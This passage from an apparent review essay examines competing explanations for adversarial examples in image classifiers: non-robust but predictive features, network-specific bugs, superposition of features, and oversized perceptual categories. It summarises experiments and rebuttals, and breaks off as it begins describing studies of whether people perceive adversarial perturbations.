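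The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another dataset using a standard network instead of the robust one. The last two columns below show accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25 and 0.5. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by a little over two of the 255 steps.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
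|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to the standard network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Against the weaker attack, the new dataset raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% with the same training method. The control shows that rebuilding the images was not enough to produce this gain. The control images mostly resemble their random starting images, so their labels look wrong, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

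Later tests found much less robustness against larger perturbations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the dataset and used AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. At a Euclidean length of 0.5, about 19% accuracy remained, close to the original figure. When the attack could change every colour value by up to 4/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.87, accuracy was 12.4% in one test and 3.5% in another. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 and measured 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

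Changing the images can therefore make a network more robust, but much less so than adversarial training. The robust network had learned which differences to ignore from a set of perturbations that people chose. The researchers used that network to make the new images, which therefore reflected that choice as well as the photographs.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The control set suggested that a network can learn from features people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly with ordinary adversarial examples:

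1. They trained a standard network on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph of class $y$, they chose a target class $t$. In one dataset they drew the target at random. In another they always took the next class on the list, so cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They perturbed the photograph until the network favoured class $t$, with a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
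4. They stored the perturbed photograph under the label $t$.
5. They trained a new network on the stored images only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They did the same with restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, turtles and insects. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
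|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 11% |

A person would learn nothing useful from the random-target set, where a picture of a cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "cat". The fixed-target set should be even worse, because its visible content predicts the training labels perfectly but by the wrong rule. A network that learned this rule would call every cat a deer and get every test photograph wrong.

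The network trained on fixed targets classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. It was trained on perturbed pictures of cats labelled "deer", but it recognised many real deer. The perturbations must have added something to the cat pictures that also occurs in photographs of deer. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the first network, the new network would have learned those accidents, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs.

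The new network did learn some of the visible rule, giving the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, to 16.2% of the test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also built a fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network. A network trained on that set gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one only 5.8%. So the useful information in the perturbations depended on attacking a network that relied on fragile features.

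Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argues that a dataset can teach a network the wrong classes even when every label looks correct to a person. Suppose someone perturbs every training photograph towards the next class but keeps the correct labels. Since the order of the classes is arbitrary, the same result implies that a network trained on these images would give 43.7% of new photographs the label of the previous class, calling cats birds, for example. Nakkiran deduced this figure and did not run the experiment.

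### Why attacks transfer, and what follows for training

Useful non-robust features could also explain why an attack on one network often fools others, even those trained on different photographs. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that uses those features to add evidence for "deer" should affect both.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned most from the perturbed images were also fooled most often by the attacks. Shared features would produce this pattern, but five architectures provide only limited evidence.

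The researchers also describe a mathematical model in which a classifier can be fragile without making any error of inference. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the best rule is the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Take just two measurements. One has mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.5, and the other has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Each separates the classes by four standard deviations, so they are equally informative. The best rule multiplies them by 4 and 200:

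$$s = 4x_1+200x_2.$$

A typical image of the positive class scores $4 + 4 = 8$. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.04 reduces the score to zero, while lowering $x_1$ by the same amount reduces it by only 0.16. Both changes are equally tiny in raw pixel values, but $x_2$ varies so little in the data that a change of 0.04 is as large as the whole gap between the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decide which images count as similar, and a network trained only to predict labels has no access to that decision. The researchers conclude that training robust and interpretable models will require human priors, meaning assumptions about which features should count. Without these priors, they argue, an explanation of a network's answer cannot both make sense to people and describe what the network does.

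This supports the idea that labels alone do not convey the intended concept, but it doesn't settle whether to change the data or the learner. The researchers used the same prior directly in adversarial training and indirectly in the rebuilt images.

### Leakage of robust features

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, and that each reproduced results from the relabelled datasets. None of the commentators' attempts at replication failed. The dispute was mostly about what the results meant.

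One possibility was that the networks had learned from ordinary robust features. In the random-target set, these features start out unrelated to the labels, but an attack can push them slightly towards the target. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that an attack can move by 0.1. Before the attack, the feature averages zero for both randomly assigned labels. Afterwards, it averages $+0.1$ for images labelled "cat" and $-0.1$ for those labelled "dog". A linear classifier will give the feature a small positive weight, which is enough to classify every unaltered photograph correctly.

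Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much such leakage could contribute. He trained a linear classifier on the random-target images, using only ten linear features that he could prove to be robust. It classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. He calls this a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. He compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for this dataset, so leakage could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests.

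The same test on the fixed-target set gave 6.8%, which is below chance. This is expected because images with the robust features of a cat are labeled "deer" throughout that set, and a small perturbation cannot reverse those features. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-target result. The 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

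### Learning from wrong labels

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, produced a similar effect without perturbing any images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data and had it label the training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 photographs it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

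In another experiment, Wallace labeled pictures of clothing using a network that classifies handwritten digits, so a dress might get the label "8". A second network, trained only on these pictures and labels, classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace sees both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as cases of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Even a wrong answer contains information about the network that gave it. On this view, the second network can partly recover the first one's rule without the perturbations.

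Engstrom and colleagues reply that feature distillation is exactly what they claim to have found. If the first network's rule relied on something that predicted nothing in real photographs, a copy of that rule would predict nothing either. They suggest, for example, that Wallace's network might have labelled a horse on a green background "frog". The second network would still learn from this wrong label that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

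The reply successfully defends Ilyas and colleagues' main claim, but Wallace's experiments do rule out the simpler argument that a network's success with wrong labels proves it learned from invisible features, because green backgrounds are visible. The evidence for invisible features is that Ilyas and colleagues assigned labels by a random draw or a fixed list, so a misleading background could not influence the choice. In the fixed-target set, where leakage cannot help either, the useful information must have come from the perturbations.

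### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran asked whether every adversarial example contains such information. He trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 and designed an attack that fools one network $f$ while leaving the ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the right answer. Where the usual attack minimises only the loss for the target class $t$, his minimises

$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

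The second term penalises any change that lowers the other networks' confidence in the true class $y$. With changes of up to 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against $f$, almost as often as the usual attack. But it produced the target answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual one.

Nakkiran then built fixed-target training sets with both attacks and trained a new network on each:

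| Attack used to make the training set | Test answers that match the true label | Test answers that match the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible rule, which was to label cats "deer", and learned almost nothing about the true classes. His perturbations therefore contained little or no useful evidence, although they fooled the network he attacked. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, and concludes that the usual attack finds features but that bugs are also abundant.

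Nakkiran's figures for the usual attack also qualify the original result. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the network followed the fragile features more often than the visible rule (43.7% to 16.2%). In his version with changes of up to 8/255, it followed the visible rule more often. How much a network relies on fragile features rather than visible ones therefore depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

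Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset in which vulnerability has a different cause. Each image is entirely black or entirely white except for slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on the scale from $-1$ for black to $+1$ for white. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer for almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, which made its scores change very steeply.

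Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and they deny having claimed otherwise. They had argued that defects in the models are an incomplete explanation because adversarial examples can also come from useful features. Fixing the bugs would therefore still leave networks that rely on useful but fragile features. They also deny that the dataset is the only cause, since some architectures might never learn the fragile features it contains.

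Nakkiran also argues that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is vacuous. Suppose a new feature is made by adding to a robust feature the strength of some pixel pattern that never occurs in real photographs. The new feature has the same values as the old one on all real images, so it is just as useful. But an attacker can change it at will by adding the pattern to an image, so it meets the definition. Any data distribution with a robust feature would then also have a useful, non-robust one.

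Goh found a similar flaw by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. But he notes that the fixed-target experiment can distinguish this mixture from a fragile feature that is itself useful. An attack on the mixture would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn a wrong rule from the visible part left unchanged. The 43.7% therefore supports a stronger claim than can be stated with the current definition, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that finding a better one is an open problem.

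### Fragile features and other changes to images

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the debate focused too much on tiny perturbations. According to a summary of their comment by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, they treat non-robust features as a special case of a wider problem, networks' reliance on superficial correlations. These can fail whenever the images change, with or without an attacker. One of their examples is the networks that classify photographs from fine detail alone. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations cover only a fraction of the changes a network should withstand. They added that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would remove, and had not traced it to useful features.

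Tests on medical images support the connection. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets. Networks trained on the perturbed images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where it would give 50%. When the researchers added noise or blur to the test images, changed their contrast or compressed them, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance, except on the pneumonia X-rays. Most of the features that an attacker could reverse were therefore also unreliable under more ordinary disturbances. Because the targets were random, some of the original accuracy may have come from the leakage that Goh measured.

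Non-robust features may cause errors even without an attacker or a blurred image. *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these features. A feature that predicts labels well on average can still point to the wrong class in a particular photograph, as grass does when it suggests a cow in an empty meadow.

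### Whether the features help under other training methods

So far, "useful" has meant useful for predicting labels. Li and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a feature is truly useful only if it also helps networks that learn without labels. They tried three ways of training such networks. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

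Li and colleagues used images of the kind in the control set above, which they had matched to a standard network's internal features. They trained a network with each method, and then trained a linear classifier on its internal features to see how well these predicted the labels. They divided each accuracy by the one they got with natural images, so a score of 1 means no loss. These are some of the results for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes:

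| Training method | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion model | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if they shared an architecture, but transferred well between different architectures trained on labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method rather than "real" features.

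The images account for part of this result. Their visible content comes mostly from randomly chosen photographs and has little to do with the labels. A method that never sees the labels is likely to learn this conspicuous content rather than the faint patterns, so it would do badly in this test even if the patterns predicted the labels well. The results also do not contradict the fixed-target experiment, because Li and colleagues did not use its relabelled images.

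Their stricter definition also changes the question. The fourth premise requires only that a feature predict the label on the training distribution and differ from the intended concept, and a shortcut tied to training on labels meets both conditions. The results do challenge the idea that fragile features are simply there in the images and that any learner will find them. The training method helps determine which features a network learns, so the poor transfer is further evidence that the data are only part of the cause.

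### How many adversarial examples use features

Nakkiran constructed his bugs deliberately, which leaves open how often they occur in ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues tried to find out by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They compared the copies' average prediction before and after the perturbation. If the average also changed, the perturbation had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned from the data. Otherwise, it had probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

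To put this on a common scale, they divided the change in the copies' answers by the average difference in answers between real images of the two classes:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the copies' average output, JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average of this distance over pairs of real images from classes $y$ and $t$. A value near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output much as a real change from a cat to a deer would, and a value near 0 means it hardly changes the output.

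The two kinds of example also behaved differently when the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured them. Examples from an ordinary attack of up to 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Among examples designed not to affect other networks, 85.7% returned to the correct label.

When attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks were very weak, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs, but most of those from stronger attacks used non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues stress that bugs and non-robust features probably lie on a continuum. Their method could also miscount, because copies of one architecture may share a weakness unrelated to the data, which the score would count as a feature.

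They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, protects networks specifically against bugs. Different adversarial examples may therefore need different remedies. A richer dataset could make a fragile feature useless for predicting labels, but it might do nothing about a quirk of one trained network.

The fourth premise holds in a narrower form. Some adversarial examples exploit features that do predict the labels, but this does not show that all of them do. A single image that fools a single network is not enough to tell whether it exploits such features. Better evidence comes from testing whether the same perturbation also fools separately trained networks, or whether a new network can learn something true about the classes from many such images.

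## Explanations from overlapping features and oversized categories

Two other explanations attribute adversarial examples at least partly to the network. The first is that a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so the features interfere with one another. The second is that it accepts far too many images as members of each category. Either would be a problem for the argument's conclusion that richer datasets would bring learned concepts closer to human ones, because better photographs might not fix the weakness.

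### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with two numbers can have only two directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores a third feature, some directions must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

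Suppose the three features are "cat", "truck" and "ship", and their directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The inner product of any two is $\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac12$. If the features are present with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer holds $h = a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. The next layer can read the strength of "cat" by taking the inner product with $v_1$:

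$$v_1\cdot h = a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. This interference does no harm if the picture shows only a cat. The three readings are then 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do between layers, gives the correct 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features have strength 1, the directions cancel and every reading is zero, as it would be for a picture with none of them. Superposition therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

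An attacker can produce combinations of features that photographs don't contain. With only three features this takes large changes, but real layers may store many more. If 100 directions of length one share 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square inner product between them is at least 0.2. If every pair overlaps by that amount, changing 99 of the features by 0.05 each, up or down as needed, moves the reading of the hundredth by $99\times0.05\times0.2$, or about 1, which is as much as adding or removing that feature itself.

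The sum resembles the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, but superposition also gives a reason for the "cat" reading to respond to unrelated features. Under superposition, a network could store only features that people use and still make these mistakes.

### Experiments on small artificial networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. The task has no images or labels, but it lets researchers measure superposition exactly and control it. When features are rare, they seldom appear together and interfere with each other, so a network stores more of them.

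Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of the time down to 10%. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are present also changes the inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with more superposition look more robust than they are.

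They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training, in which the network is trained on perturbed inputs, reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In two networks they compared closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary one as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

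*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task in which each input contains some numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recompute the answer after an attack and tell whether the network had made a mistake or the attack had changed which class was correct.

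When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size the researchers tried. With two dimensions, accuracy under a fixed attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Overlap between features is therefore enough to create adversarial examples in this setting, although Stevinson and colleagues do not claim it is necessary.

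They also derived the best perturbation for turning class $s$ into class $t$:

$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

Here $W$ maps the input to the internal dimensions, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In the three-feature example, turning "cat" into "truck" means changing the inputs for cat, truck and ship in the proportions −3/2, 3/2 and 0. The ship input stays the same because its direction overlaps equally with the other two. In a less symmetrical arrangement, the attack would change the ship input too.

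Perturbations from a standard attack pointed in nearly the direction the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Because the network is linear, the formula gives the best attack whether or not the features overlap, so this match is weak evidence that overlap causes the weakness. The failed attacks on networks with enough dimensions are better evidence.

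Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile features that several networks learn, but the experiments suggest that attacks could also transfer because networks share a pattern of overlapping features. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, separately trained networks arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data produced this shared pattern, so the data are partly responsible in this case too.

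### Which features robust training drops

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not establish why. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent.

Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and designated 30 features in advance as robust, with an amplitude of 6.0, and 70 as non-robust, with an amplitude of 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. A normally trained network dropped no features at the two highest levels.

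The experiment's design makes the exact match very likely. A feature that is 30 times weaker contributes about 1/900 as much to the squared error that the network is trained to reduce. The attack's perturbation is a tenth as long as the average input, whose length depends mostly on the strong features. At the highest sparsity tested, the perturbation is therefore about five times as large as a weak feature's entire signal. Storing a signal that the attack can overwhelm so easily would do little to reduce the network's error.

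"Non-robust" also means something different here, because Elimadi's network has no labels for a feature to predict. He acknowledges that his version of the idea is only an approximation. In his first experiment, all the features had the same amplitude, and adversarial training still made the network drop more of them. He had limited that test to the range of sparsity where this happens consistently, but the result still suggests that robust training can reduce crowding without a separate class of fragile features to remove.

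If the mechanism carries over to real images, fragile features and superposition could be parts of one explanation of adversarial examples. Fragile features would be unreliable themselves, and by taking up space they would also make the remaining features easier to disturb.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features a real network stores, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. They applied them to ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

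Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the robust networks have less superposition, and they know of no other explanation. But a robust network's activity could be easier to rebuild because it varies less from image to image, however much its features overlap.

They also counted how many directions were active at the same time. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, the average rose from 126 for normal photographs to 351 under a strong attack that takes many small steps, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks disturb many overlapping features at once. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the stronger attack is better at exploiting interference that builds up over several layers. Some of the increase may also come from the autoencoders, which learned their dictionaries from ordinary activity and may need more directions to describe unusual activity.

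Stevinson and colleagues controlled the crowding in one layer of an image classifier. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they used the overlaps to predict how the scores would change for classes other than the original and target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

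These are the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 2/255:

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual changes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well when the layer is crowded. But giving the ten classes ten dimensions hardly improved accuracy under attack. The most crowded network lost about 80% of its correct answers, and the least crowded one lost about 85%. In the artificial task, giving the network enough dimensions stopped the attacks completely.

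Stevinson and colleagues argue from these accuracies that adversarial vulnerability isn't due only to a lack of capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack barely changed. This also suggests that crowding in the final layer isn't the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. Earlier layers may still be crowded, and the experiment didn't control crowding there.

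A network can also crowd its features when it has spare dimensions. The researchers tested vision transformers with 384 internal dimensions and no added narrow layer. When they strengthened weight decay, a common training method that pulls weights towards zero, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Crowding therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size.

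### Whether richer data would reduce the overlap

More varied photographs could make the crowding worse. Training on pictures of cows in barns, on beaches and in trailers can lead a network to represent barns, beaches and trailers too, but it doesn't add dimensions to the network's layers. A larger network may not solve this either. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger models need larger autoencoder dictionaries, which suggests that the number of stored features grows with the space available. They also cite evidence that larger models are only slightly more robust.

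New photographs could, however, improve how a network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere less. If so, photographs of cows in barns might lead a network to keep the directions for "cow" and "barn" apart. But an attacker can use combinations that appear in no photograph. With 100 features that are each either present or absent, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many for a dataset.

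New images could also reduce the number of features worth storing. If a faint pixel pattern appeared equally often with every label, it would no longer help the network predict labels, and training would be less likely to preserve it. Elimadi's result suggests that removing such features would free some space, although he removed them by changing the training method rather than the data.

In a more direct test, Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million images in 21,843 categories and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were about equally far apart, in an order that varied between training runs. By contrast, networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had repeatedly placed similar classes, such as cat and dog, near each other.

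Broader training therefore changed which classes interfered most, but it didn't remove the interference, because ten directions must overlap in fewer than ten dimensions. The experiment measured how the classes were arranged, not accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether the change made the network more robust.

### Categories that accept static

The other explanation concerns which images a network classifies as cats, regardless of the features it uses. A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all possible images that it assigns to that class with high confidence. The possible images include every combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these combinations look like television static.

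To sample this set, researchers start with random pixel values and adjust them in small steps until the network is confident that the image shows, say, a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how the resulting images vary. One measure is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along the $i$-th of their main directions of variation. If the images vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has variance 1 and nine others have only 0.01, it is about 1.2. The participation ratio is thus a count of dimensions that gives little weight to directions with little variation.

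For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one class, it is only about 10. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours to find how many directions the set has locally, gives about 24 for these photographs. For CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description, the ratio is about 135,000 out of 150,528.

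Searching for images that CLIP confidently matches to "a photo of a bedroom" turns up samples that look like static. The same search with a string of random letters also finds confident matches that look like static. Finding a confident match for a description is therefore no evidence that CLIP has learned what the description means.

Supporters of this explanation argue that such large sets make adversarial examples unavoidable. If the "cat" set spreads through almost all of image space, every picture of a dog or truck will be close to it. A simple model shows the effect. Let a category be a flat set with $d$ dimensions inside an image space with $D$ dimensions, and let it extend far enough in each of its own directions. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is then

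$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Only the directions missing from the set add to the distance, so with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 509 for a set with 20 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060.

This explanation predicts that more robust networks have categories with fewer dimensions, and tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness support it. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. The squared distance from random static to a category rose from almost zero for the largest categories to about 600 for the smallest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet showed a similar relation.

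The samples also changed. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy were still unrecognisable.

### Whether the human category is really so small

The comparison with natural photographs is unfair to the networks, because those photographs are only a small sample of the images that people would accept as members of a category. If each colour value in a photograph of a cat is changed by any amount up to 4/255, people will still see a cat, and the changes can be made in all 3,072 directions. The human category, taken over all possible images, therefore has full dimension as well.

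The participation ratio barely reflects this problem. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions and the colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding the faint noise raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.03, because the new directions have so little variance. The nearest-neighbour method is much more sensitive to faint noise because it measures variation at the smallest scale. Stronger noise around a still recognisable object can also raise the participation ratio. In an informal check, both methods gave about 250 for such images. That happens to be close to the ratio for the most robust networks, but the number depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

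The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of how many images a set contains. A cube half as wide as image space in every direction has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only one part in $2^{3072}$ of the space. To support the claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, researchers would have to estimate the volume of both sets.

The sampling method creates a further problem. The search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a slight change is enough, the final images will still vary in almost every direction because the starting images did. A million images of pure static would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the standard network. When the informal check started from plain colours instead, the ratio was only about 3. A plain colour has three degrees of freedom (red, green and blue),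 and the search apparently added very little variation.

The measured dimension of a category therefore depends heavily on how far the search has to move. In a robust network, the search has to move further, so the final images resemble the static less and the ratio falls. This makes the correlation with robust accuracy less surprising. The correlation also doesn't show that a smaller category causes the robustness, because adversarial training could increase the distance directly and lower the ratio as a by-product.

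It also weakens an argument against Ilyas and colleagues. Supporters of the oversized-category explanation say that fragile features alone cannot explain why the whole category has fewer dimensions in robust networks. But a network that ignores fragile features should also need larger changes to static before it becomes confident, which would lower the ratio in the same way.

The samples are better evidence than the number of dimensions because using them doesn't require an estimate of how many dimensions the human category has. Standard networks confidently classify some images as cats or bedrooms when people see only static, and almost any random starting image is close to one of these images. In more robust networks, the nearest confidently classified image is further away and occasionally looks like the right animal.

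### What each explanation implies about data

Training on photographs alone is unlikely to stop networks from classifying static with such confidence. Static almost never occurs in the training distribution, so the loss hardly constrains the network's output for it. CLIP was trained on a broad collection of captioned images, yet it still matches static to a description of a bedroom with high confidence.

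Richer data therefore looks most promising against fragile features, but only if the new images stop those features from predicting the labels. The explanations can also all be true of the same network, which may rely on fragile features, pack them closely and be overconfident about static. The table includes the bugs that Nakkiran constructed.

| Explanation | What the network learned | Should more data cure the weakness? |
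|---|---|---|
| Many small effects add up | Possibly useful features, combined in a nearly linear way | Probably not; a less linear network might help |
| Fragile but predictive features | Real patterns in the photographs that people ignore | Only if the patterns no longer predict the labels in the new data |
| Bugs | Accidents of one trained network | Not reliably, though fewer wrong labels may help |
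| Superposition | Possibly the right features, stored with too much overlap | Uncertain; new images can add features to store or make some unnecessary |
| Oversized categories | Good answers for photographs, with little to limit confidence elsewhere | Unlikely with ordinary photographs alone |

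## Whether people perceive these features, and whether they count as concepts

Networks use some features that people don't notice, but this alone doesn't show that the networks lack the human concept. A jeweller with a magnifying glass uses marks that customers can't see, yet both mean the same thing by "diamond". People may also respond to faint patterns without being able to report them, and several teams have tested this by showing people adversarial images.

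### A brief look

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, so guessing would be right half the time.

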